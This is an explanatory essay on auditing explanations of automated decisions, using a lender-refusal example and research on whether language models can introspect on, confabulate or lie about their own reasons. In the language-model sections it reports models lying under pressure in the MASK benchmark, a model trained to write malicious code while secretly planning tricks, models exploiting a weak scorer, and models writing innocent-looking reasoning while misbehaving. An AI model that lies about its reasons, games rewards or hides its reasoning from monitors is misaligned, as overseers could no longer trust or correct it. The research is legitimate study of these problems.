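Ana and Ben will probably never meet, but applicants could pool their letters, or a regulator could collect them. Researchers did something similar when they used 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge prices. Loan applicants would have to share more private information, such as their savings. If they didn't coordinate, they would also duplicate one another's cases. With 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant, it would take roughly 7,000 people to make it likely that every kind was included.

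Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much an auditor can learn from a pool of letters. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each one received, but can't choose the cases or look at the lender's rule. Each explanation consists of a region, meaning the group of people it covers, and a simple rule for predicting decisions about them. If Ana reads her letter as a claim about everyone who earns less than 30,000, those people are the region and "refuse them" is the simple rule.

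The audit works as follows:

1. For each explanation, find the other people in the pool who fall inside its region.
2. Work out the share of them whose decisions the explanation gets wrong.
3. Count the explanation as a failure if this share reaches a limit set in advance.
4. Estimate how many applicants in the whole population receive explanations that fail.

Suppose 20 other people in the pool earn less than 30,000, and eight of them got loans. Ana's explanation is then wrong about 40% of the 20, so it fails if the error limit is 10%.

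The difficulty depends mainly on how many people each explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality, λ, as the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. If every explanation covers a tenth of all applicants, a pool of 200 will contain about 20 people to check each one against. If some explanations cover only one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs a pool of 200,000 to get about 20 people for each of those.

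They prove that no cleverer method can avoid this in general. Let γ be the limit in step 3, ε₁ the error the auditor will tolerate in applying that limit, and ε₂ the error in the final estimate. Write ε for the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For any auditing method, there are a decision rule and a set of explanations on which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, if the pool contains no more than

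c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

people, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this is nearly proportional to 1/λ. An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many small regions, but the proof uses decision rules for which a few people from a region provide no information at all.

There is better news when the regions are large. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a pool of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

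people is enough. This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so explanations that cover a tenth as many people take roughly ten times as many letters to check.

The region an explanation covers can be tiny when a system uses many facts about each person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the system accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation is a ball around one point on the outer sphere, split by a flat boundary into an accepted side and a refused side. With d facts about each person, any such explanation either is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in its ball or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is a third of the population with two facts and less than one person in a billion with 20, so an accurate explanation with 20 facts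 would probably cover only the person who received it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that only an outside auditor with more access to the model could. That is too pessimistic for a case like Ana's. The spheres are an artificial example, and the lower bound is for the worst rule and explanations an auditor could face. They also say that explanations can be auditable when they cover simple ranges of a few facts, as a lender's might. Their auditor has a harder job than Ana, because it has to estimate how often the explanations fail overall. Ana only wants to know whether hers is false, and one accepted applicant who earns less than 30,000 can show that it is.

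The audit can also miss a false explanation. If a lender attributed a decision to an applicant's pension when it was really based on age, the explanation could still pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat passing as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

### Later work on the same problem

Users who can't verify such explanations might still learn something from them. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg co-wrote, defines when an explanation is informative. The method starts with all the rules a lender might be using, removes those that disagree with the decision about Ana, and then removes those that would have led to a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the set of rules left after the second removal is less complex than the set left after the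 first. A set's complexity is, roughly, how well its rules can match random answers.

Many popular methods fail this test unless something is already known about the lender's rule. The counterfactual "with an income of 30,000 you would have got the loan" fixes the decision at one more point, but the rule could still approve or refuse someone who earns 31,000. The counterfactual becomes informative if the lender also guarantees that small changes in an applicant's details produce only small changes in the score. Similarly, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees that reach a decision after only a few questions. The other remedy is for the lender to say how similar to Ana's case another case must be for the explanation to hold.

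Günther and colleagues call current explanations of single cases "meaningless" without such additions. They are right about someone trying to learn the lender's rule. But if the counterfactual is true, Ana still learns that an extra 2,000 a year would get her the loan, which may be all she wants to know.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about region size by studying how much data it takes to estimate the average decision among each person's neighbours, where "neighbours" can mean any group that includes the person. An auditor has to estimate this average when an explanation predicts the same decision for its whole region. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, there is only one average to estimate, and a small sample is enough. But if the population contains many separate neighbourhoods, each with both acceptances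 and refusals, the auditor has to sample them all. If there are infinitely many, no amount of data guarantees a good estimate.

This remains true even if the auditor knows the decision rule exactly, because the average also depends on who applies. An auditor who could run lender B's rule would see that it accepts people who earn 25,000 and are under 60. To work out how often "we refuse people on low incomes" is wrong in practice, she would still need to know how many low-earning applicants are under 60. So the extra access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend would have to cover the lender's applicants as well as its model.

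*ExpProof* (2025) shows how a lender can keep its model secret and still prove that it used the same model for everyone and computed each explanation correctly from that model. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof would stop the club's trick of inventing a new rule for each visitor. As *ExpProof* acknowledges, it wouldn't stop a lender from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, so the comparison with Ben would still be worth making even if the proof were valid.

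### Predicting a language model's next answer

The same kind of test works for language models, and it is easier to run because anyone with query access can invent the comparison cases. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed judging a model's explanation by whether it helps a person predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. The person predicts each answer from the explanation, then checks it against the model's actual answer. They score explanations on precision, the share of predictions that are correct, and generality, the variety of questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

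This example uses the variant of lender D in which the model both makes and explains the decision, and here the model has learned lender B's rule. A tester reads Ana's letter as "we refuse people who earn less than 30,000" and tries four applicants who all owe 10,000.

| Altered applicant | Prediction from the letter | The model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 62, earns 40,000 | Loan | Refusal |
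| Aged 45, earns 28,000 | Refusal | Loan |
| Aged 45, earns 40,000 | Loan | Loan |
| Aged 62, earns 15,000 | Refusal | Refusal |

Precision is 50%, but even that overstates how much the letter helped. A tester who had never seen it, and assumed that lenders turn down low earners, might have made the same four predictions. An explanation should get credit only for how much it improves on what people would have guessed without it. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people when they compared readers of the Updike scene with outsiders.

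Chen and colleagues found that explanations by 2023 models, including GPT-4, had low precision, and that those people found plausible were no more precise than the others. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The planted-hint experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide newer but narrower evidence. Each hint that changes an answer creates the equivalent of an incoherent pair, because nothing else in the question differs. A reader of an explanation that omits the hint would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. Young found many such explanations, but their share isn't a general failure rate for predictions, because the experiment counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer.

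An explanation that predicts well may still not name what drives the model. Wang and colleagues object that tests of this type compare only a model's inputs and outputs, so they reveal its internal workings indirectly at best. Their own results show that looking inside can mislead too. The overlap between the concepts behind a model's direct answers and those behind its reasoned answers was almost no guide to how much the shared concepts mattered. When the overlap was above the median, deleting the shared concepts had an above-median effect on the answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

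### Reasons that nobody can refute

A lender that expects people to compare its letters can make them hard to contradict, most easily by being vague. "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" is true of everyone the lender refuses, and no loan to Ben could contradict it. "Your income was one of the factors we considered" is almost as safe.

The lender can also make the reason very narrow. An example from Le Merrer and Trédan's proof is "because it is specifically you", which doesn't commit the lender to anything about anyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations worthless, although one that covers only Ana gets a perfect score in their audit because no one else's decision can contradict it.

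A third way for the lender to avoid being proved wrong is to add exceptions later. When Ben's case comes up, the lender may reply that it overlooks low incomes in people who have lived at the same address for ten years. That could be true, and Ana could test it by finding someone who earns 28,000, has just moved house and still got a loan. But if the lender can add another exception after every discovery, its account will fit any set of decisions. So somebody has to record the reason and its exceptions before the comparison cases come in.

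Importance scores are hard to refute, even when nobody intends them to be. If a tool reports that income contributed 60% of the refusal and debt 40%, that doesn't tell us what should happen to Ben. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg left SHAP out of their analysis because they couldn't say which other people its scores cover or what the scores predict about those people.

A testable reason must give a condition that outsiders can check, the decision that follows and the exceptions to expect. It must also cover enough people for an outsider to find some of them. One example is "This year we refused every applicant who earned less than 30,000, which was a fifth of all applicants." A pool of 100 applicants should include about 20 who earned less than that. If the lender had in fact accepted a tenth of these low earners, the chance that all 20 in the pool were refused would be only 12%. If the reason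 covered one applicant in 1,000, an equally strong test would need a pool of about 20,000.

An honest lender with a complicated model may have no reason to give that is both broad and exact. It could still write, "We refuse about 85% of applicants with your income and debts." Ben's loan alone wouldn't refute that, but if 20 out of 30 applicants with similar income and debts had got loans, the claim would be very hard to defend.

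## Telling a lie from an honest mistake

Ben's loan can prove that Ana's letter misled her. But lenders B, C and D all use the same rule, so comparing cases can't show which of them sent it. The lenders differ in what their staff knew when they wrote to Ana. B's staff knew that her age had decided the case, C's staff trusted a tool, and D's staff never asked.

To prove that a false letter was a lie, someone has to show that the writer knew the true reason and gave a different one. The letter is evidence of what the lender asserted, but what the writer knew is harder to establish. Suppose the age rule was in a staff manual. The writer may have had the manual on his desk, may have read it a year ago, or may never have opened it, in which case he was at most negligent.

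### Records, convenient errors and changing reasons

The best evidence is usually a record from the time of the decision. An email that reads "turn her down because of her age, but put income in the letter" shows that the sender knew the real reason and planned to give another, and courts have decided cases on internal documents like it. A record that agrees with the letter is much weaker evidence, because a lender that expected trouble could have put the false reason in its files too.

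Errors that mostly favour the lender are also suspicious. Suppose an auditor finds 20 false letters, and 18 of them give a reason that is safer for the lender than the real one. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the lender, the chance of 18 or more helping it would be about one in 5,000. But honest errors aren't always equally likely to go either way. Lender C's tool has no age column, so it can never give age as a reason, and all its mistakes about older applicants favour the lender. If a lender wrongly admitted to age discrimination in a letter, the letter would also draw complaints and somebody would correct it, while errors in the lender's favour can remain for years even if nobody planned them.

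Finally, the manager may give a new reason each time Ana refutes the last one. Liars do this, but so would an honest underwriter who never knew why he refused her and offers the most likely theory each time. Changing a reason can be a sign of honesty, since C's staff ought to drop the income story once they hear about Ben. Trying every reason except the one the evidence points to is stronger evidence of a lie.

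A defender of the manager could attribute all of this to self-serving bias. On this account, he wants to think well of himself, so he avoids looking at the age figures, remembers the respectable part of the rule, and finds another respectable reason whenever the last one fails. He believes everything he says. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which patients with certain brain lesions confidently give coherent but false accounts of their own behaviour and believe them.

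This objection works well against convenient errors and changing reasons, even when they occur together. It can also explain some records, such as a note in which the manager discusses Ana's age and then talks himself into worrying about her income. It is much weaker against the email, because nobody can order someone to put income in the letter instead of age without telling the two apart.

It also fits poorly with a manager who acts on the real reason whenever doing so benefits him. Suppose he tells his sales team not to advertise to people over 60 because the lender won't approve them. If he had really persuaded himself that age didn't matter, he would presumably have spent money advertising to them. A good test of sincerity is to compare what someone says when the truth would hurt him with what he says or does when the truth is useful to him. Researchers have built a similar test for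 language models.

### Whether a model can report on itself

In the variant of lender D where a language model both makes the decision and writes the letter, there may be no revealing emails, but researchers can experiment on the model. They need to know whether it has any access to its own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats Sarkar's argument that a model has no such access because it produces its explanations by the same process as any other text.

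Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of something inside itself:

- accuracy: its description is true;
- grounding: the description would have been different if the internal state had been different;
- internality: the model didn't work the description out by reading its own earlier output;
- metacognitive representation: the model registered the fact about its own state before putting it into words.

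A model that always cites income will be right about the applicants it did refuse for low incomes. Its explanations still aren't grounded, because it would have given the same explanation for Ana.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment by Binder and colleagues that tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information an outsider didn't have. This is close to what Ana needs, because a model that can predict how it would treat her at 59 has the information that her age decides the outcome.

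*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage for explanations. A model's own explanation was a better guide to what it would do in other cases than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. Some of that advantage might come from models reading their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

Results are less encouraging when a model has to name the change that would reverse its decision. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at suggesting edits that reversed it. But guiding them with a rationale produced edits that looked more like human choices and were less effective at reversing the decision. Readers could easily mistake such an explanation for a more honest one.

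### Planting a thought

Lindsey tested access more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when he asked it about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

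Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. But when Lindsey simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected word. He also warns that a model's further remarks, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be made up.

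Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently checked a record of what it had been about to say, which is a real form of access to its earlier internal state. By falsifying that record, Lindsey could make it give a false account of its intention.

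Others have found signs of the same ability in models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model detected many injections, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively, but they often misidentified the injected concept, commonly guessing "apple".

A model may also register more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that injections changed the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, even though the model usually wrote that it had noticed nothing. The paper also cites an experiment in which removing the internal patterns behind a model's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Some denials may therefore reflect how developers have trained models to talk about themselves, so "I don't know why I decided that" doesn't prove that the model has no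 access to its reasons.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result after altering the computations of eight downloadable models and asking each whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance. The pooled score from the main set of trials was about 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5. Yet the activations of two of the models contained information about the change that the models didn't report. A simple statistical test on those activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

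These models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas *Latent Introspection* found signals in models with 32 and 70 billion. Training also makes a difference. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though some of the alterations were of kinds it hadn't seen in training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) goes further and proposes training models to describe the mechanisms behind their answers.

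Ferrara's untrained models are like lender C. The age rule is in C's computer, but the people who write the letters don't know it. When researchers find the true reason somewhere inside a model, they still have to show that it was available to the part of the process that wrote the explanation.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find the part of a model's activity that the model can talk about. For each word in the vocabulary, they worked out which pattern of activations, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

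That small part controls most of what the model reports. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the activations for its chosen item with those for another. When they swapped only the reportable part, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, which held about 93% of the variation, it did so in 5%.

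In a different swap, researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the language was French when asked, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model could perhaps refuse older applicants in the same automatic way, while its explanation drew on something else. The false explanation in its letter would then be much more like a confabulation than a lie.

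However, a reason that is missing from the reportable part at first can still appear there later. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no number appeared among the reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the number appeared and the model usually answered correctly. So if a reason wasn't in reportable form when a model made a decision, that doesn't show the model lacked access to it. Researchers also have to check what happens when they ask the model about it.

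Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, examined that moment in an experiment with a known cause. A sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give it. When asked why they had chosen that answer, three of the four models tested gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The process that wrote the explanations either never used the expert's opinion or used it without naming it, and the explanations look the same in both cases.

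To find out which was right, Eftekharizadeh looked for the pattern in the activations that recorded which answer the expert had named, then altered it while the model explained itself. In the most promising model, this changed the likely output far more than altering a random pattern did. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way, with the labels for the expert's answer scrambled, produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the apparent evidence of access had nothing to do with the expert. One model passed one of the tests, but the alterations being compared weren't equally large, so that result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether these models had access to the real cause.

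The introspection experiments therefore support only the conclusion that some models can sometimes report some of what happens inside them. They are not enough to assume that a particular model had accurate information about why it refused Ana.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Suppose the model does have access. Researchers must then show that its letter contradicts what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this for statements about checkable facts, such as the American poverty rate. Their test works as follows:

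1. Give the model a task that creates pressure to say something false, such as writing a press statement for someone who would prefer a different figure.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the answer is yes or no, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have another language model identify the position that each reply takes.
4. Compare the reply under pressure with the neutral answers to measure honesty, and the neutral answers with the truth to measure accuracy.

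The poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model gives that figure when asked neutrally but writes 4% in the press statement, it has lied, even though its neutral answer was accurate. A model that gives 4% both times is inaccurate but honest. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie.

They tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among ten well-known models, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting result is that, in a group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

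The weak point is the definition of belief, which counts whatever a model says consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. A model that told the same lie in every setting would pass as honest. Pressure might also change what the model believes instead of only what it says, so Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, instead of measuring the intention to deceive. As a check, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had just lied. Its replies agreed with their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

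Researchers could adapt MASK to test statements about a model's own reasons, which it doesn't do now. They could ask the model neutrally why it refused Ana, then warn it that complaints about age are expensive and ask it for a letter.

| Neutral answer | Reason in the letter | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Income | A lie |
| Age | Age | An honest explanation |
| Income | Income | A confabulation, or a lie that the model keeps up |
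| Different each time | Income | No settled belief, so closer to bullshit |

But the neutral answer is itself an after-the-fact explanation. For the poverty rate, a model can draw on what it learned in training, and researchers can look up the figure. The model may have to guess when asked why it refused Ana. If it guesses "age" and the letter then cites income, the mismatch would look like a lie even if the model had no access to its reason. A better neutral question is what it would do if she were 59, because researchers can run that case and check its answer.

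### Looking for lies in the activations

A lie-detecting probe is a formula that estimates whether a model is lying from its activations. To train one, researchers need statements already labelled as honest or dishonest. They might have the model answer the same questions truthfully and then under instructions to deceive. They record the activations in both conditions and find the direction that best separates them, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". They then set a threshold that few honest answers cross.

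Such a probe can work only if lies have something in common inside the model. But the direction it finds may track the instruction to deceive, or the falsity of the statement, instead of the model's insincerity. A probe for instructions would miss a lie the model told unprompted, and a probe for falsity would miss a true but misleading statement such as "your income is below 30,000". The tests therefore need to include sincere mistakes and kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels would be a useful control here too.

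Ren and colleagues used a related method to change behaviour. They compared activations under honest and dishonest instructions, then trained two Llama 2 models to move towards the honest pattern. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% in the smaller model and 13.1% in the larger one. Simply telling the models to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, respectively. The difference between the activations was clearly related to honesty, but these results don't show that it can be used to identify individual lies.

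Even a good probe could flag more honest letters than lies. Suppose that one letter in 20 is a lie, and that a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest letters. Out of 1,000 letters, it would flag 45 lies and about 48 honest letters.

Gurnee and colleagues found something closer to direct evidence of insincerity. In a model trained to write malicious code, their method picked up the words "secretly" and "trick". These words concern a plan to mislead, not just whether a statement is true, so they are a little like the manager's email. But the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, which made this easier than searching an unfamiliar model. Reading the chain of thought is less reliable for finding such plans, because the same researchers found signs of strategic thinking in Claude models that didn't appear in the models' written output.

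### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, it had to write a separate report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the answer had followed each one, and any doubts. During training, a separate model scored the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation raised the score. Nothing in the report affected the reward for the main answer.

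In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it didn't confess depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have hidden or missed about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the tests, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

Another experiment trained a model using a weak, easily fooled scoring model. As the trained model learned to exploit the scorer, its main answers got worse but its confessions got more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward. Penalising a model's reasoning text can have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

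OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If that is right, the failures were honest mistakes. But a model that had learned to seem confused would miss confessions in a similar way, so the claim needs evidence beyond the confessions themselves.

Confession training assumes that the model has some view of what it did, and that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that will score well. This is plausible when the model can check what it did by rereading its answer. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers, then confessed that the first one didn't seem to have 12 words, which anyone could have checked by counting. But rereading Ana's letter wouldn't tell the model whether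 her age had decided the case.

A model can also criticise itself fluently without showing better self-knowledge. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six leading models judged the ages of authors. One model's explanations were by far the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 used "stereotype" or a related word. The stereotype also affected that model's judgements the most. Its self-criticism may well have been correct, but people often expect models to stereotype, so it could have produced the same words without detecting any stereotyping in its own judgements.

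### A test that would separate the two

None of these experiments shows that a method can tell whether a model's false account of its own reasons is a lie or a confabulation. The introspection studies test whether models have access to their own internal states, but they gave the models no incentive to lie. MASK deals with outside facts, and confession training deals with whether a model followed its instructions.

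A better test would use two models that both follow lender B's rule. Researchers would train the first to predict correctly how a change of age would affect its decisions, and then reward it for keeping age out of its letters. The second would predict its own decisions no better than an outsider could. Both models' letters to Ana would give her low income as the reason for refusal. A method that detects lies should flag the first model and not the second, and should also work when the hidden reason is something other than age.

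The methods needed already exist. Ferrara trained a model to report on changes inside itself that ordinary models missed, and Liu and colleagues tested their measures on models they had deliberately trained to reason backwards from an answer in the prompt. The hardest part would be making sure that the second model really lacked access to its reasons, since a model may have access to a reason and not report it.

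Even a successful test would show only what information the model had. If lender D's manager had worked out that the model was refusing people because of their age and kept sending its letters anyway, the evidence that he knew would be in records such as his emails.

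## The case for guaranteed explanations, and whether anything else would do

Ben's loan could contradict Ana's letter only because the letter gave a reason. An argument for a right to explanations starts from this fact:

1. Nobody can expose a false reason that the decision-maker never stated.
2. Exposing one usually takes many stated reasons, so that people can compare them with one another and with the decisions.
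3. Decision-makers who are free to stay silent will explain only the decisions they are happy to explain.
4. No other evidence does the same job.

Misleading explanations will therefore be detected only where people have a guaranteed right to an explanation, whether or not the decision-maker is willing to give one.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024) gives a simpler version. If colleges had to explain their decisions, applicants could find out whether a college had marked them down for their gender or their taste in music, and could trust that "any unfair treatment will be detected". That is too optimistic, because a college that penalised women would be very unlikely to give that as its reason. The argument in four premises is more careful, because it requires only that explanations be available for checking, not that they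 be honest.

### Two meanings of "only"

The conclusion could mean only that nobody can catch a lie that nobody has told. That is true but trivial, and it is no reason to want explanations, since a law banning refusal letters would also eliminate the false ones.

The more interesting claim is that the real reason for a decision stays hidden without explanations. This matters to Ana, who needs to know about the age rule whether or not anyone lied about it. But the claim depends almost entirely on the premise that no other evidence would reveal the reason.

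The premise that many stated reasons are needed is also a little too strong, since one letter and one loan were enough to refute the reason Ana received. A larger collection helps with other questions, such as whether a lender's reasons contradict one another and whether its errors mostly favour the lender.

### Why silence might not pay

Suppose lender B refuses 100 people. Sixty are aged under 60 and earn less than 20,000, and the other 40 are older and earn more. If B can choose which refusals to explain, it will explain the first 60 and tell the other 40 that it doesn't discuss individual cases. An auditor could check every letter B sent and find them all true.

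Economists have argued that this kind of silence shouldn't work. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove how good their products are but don't have to. They concluded that buyers would treat silence as bad news, which would push sellers to disclose what they know.

Suppose there are five equally common kinds of lender, which make 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their refusals because of age, and each can prove its figure. At first, customers assume that a silent lender is average, at 20%. The lenders at 0% and 10% therefore gain by publishing their figures. That leaves silent lenders with an average of 30%, so the lender at 20% now gains by publishing too. The average of the remaining two is 35%, so the lender at 30% also publishes. Only the lender at 40% is still silent, and customers can infer its figure from its silence.

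This argument depends on lenders being able to prove what they say. If they can only make claims, the lender at 40% will claim 0% like everyone else, and customers will learn nothing from any of them. Ana can't verify her refusal letter, so it is only a claim, and the argument doesn't show that a right to such letters is unnecessary.

Silence can also have innocent causes. A lender may be protecting a trade secret or, like lender C, may not know its own reasons. Suppose that half the lenders of each kind can't publish their figures for such reasons. The lenders at 0%, 10% and 20% still publish when they can, but those that can't bring the average among silent lenders down to about 24%. The lenders at 30% and 40% stay silent because they would rather be taken for lenders at 24%. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of silence in 1985, using a model of company managers who may or may not have information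 to disclose.

Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information. The theory is also about sellers who want to attract buyers, but Lender B doesn't want customers over 60, so it loses little if its silence puts them off.

Lenders who can choose whether to explain their decisions will therefore probably do so selectively, at least while outsiders can't check the explanations. A right merely to ask for an explanation, which is all that earlier drafts of the EU's AI Act offered, wouldn't change this because, as Cardiff University points out, the decision-maker could say no. If lenders could easily prove that age had played no part in rejecting an applicant, however, silence would start to look suspicious, and the case for requiring explanations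 would be weaker.

### Vredenburgh's case for a right

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends a right to explanations on broader grounds than catching liars. One of its examples is IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

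On the account of rights she adopts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a right must protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat. It must also do this better than the alternatives, while imposing only burdens that people could reasonably accept. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. This interest matters most in powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid. If these institutions explained themselves only when they chose to, they would control whether anyone could challenge them.

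Vredenburgh would have lenders state their rules in general terms, give the reasons for those rules, and tell people what generally leads to outcomes such as repaying a loan. Lenders wouldn't have to report why they made each decision. A general rule costs less to provide than a personal explanation, and outsiders can test it more easily because it covers more people. But lender B could misstate its rule as readily as it misstated Ana's reason. Vredenburgh's best safeguard against this is free expert advice. If many rejected applicants went to the same adviser, the adviser could notice a pattern across their cases that none of them could see alone.

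Knowing a general rule has helped people correct mistakes. Australian government software looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $13,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The software would count her income as $500 every fortnight, so it might calculate that she owed money for benefits she had claimed while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the software had handled their own cases.

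Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of wrongdoing could replace an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him without explanation. But a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have known what the score meant. A candidate may also learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score without realising that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it.

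This is a good argument that explanations would help more people complain. It doesn't show that explanations are the only way to bring possible discrimination to light, since Behm's complaint began with a tip from a friend.

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues treat explanation as one of three ways to hold AI systems to account, along with statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. Explanations can show whether a factor affected a particular decision, whereas statistics describe a general pattern. Because explanations take time and money to produce, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would require an explanation only if the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, an error would be worth knowing about, and there is some reason to suspect an error.

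The need for suspicion is a problem for Ana, because nothing in her letter looks wrong. That requirement makes more sense if somebody else watches the statistics and can demand an explanation when they look bad. Vredenburgh defends looking at statistics first and demanding explanations second in hiring, where a single rejection rarely reveals an employer's motives but a pattern of rejections can oblige the employer to justify its methods.

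### Finding the real reason without an explanation

Paired testing needs no cooperation from the decision-maker. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly assigned each CV a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The experiment showed that names affected employers' decisions, though no employer had given a reason for rejecting anyone. A similar test would be harder to run on loans, because a lender would look up an invented applicant's credit history and find none.

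An audit of outcomes compares a system's decisions or scores with what happens to people. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues did this in 2019 for a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They compared its risk scores with the records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

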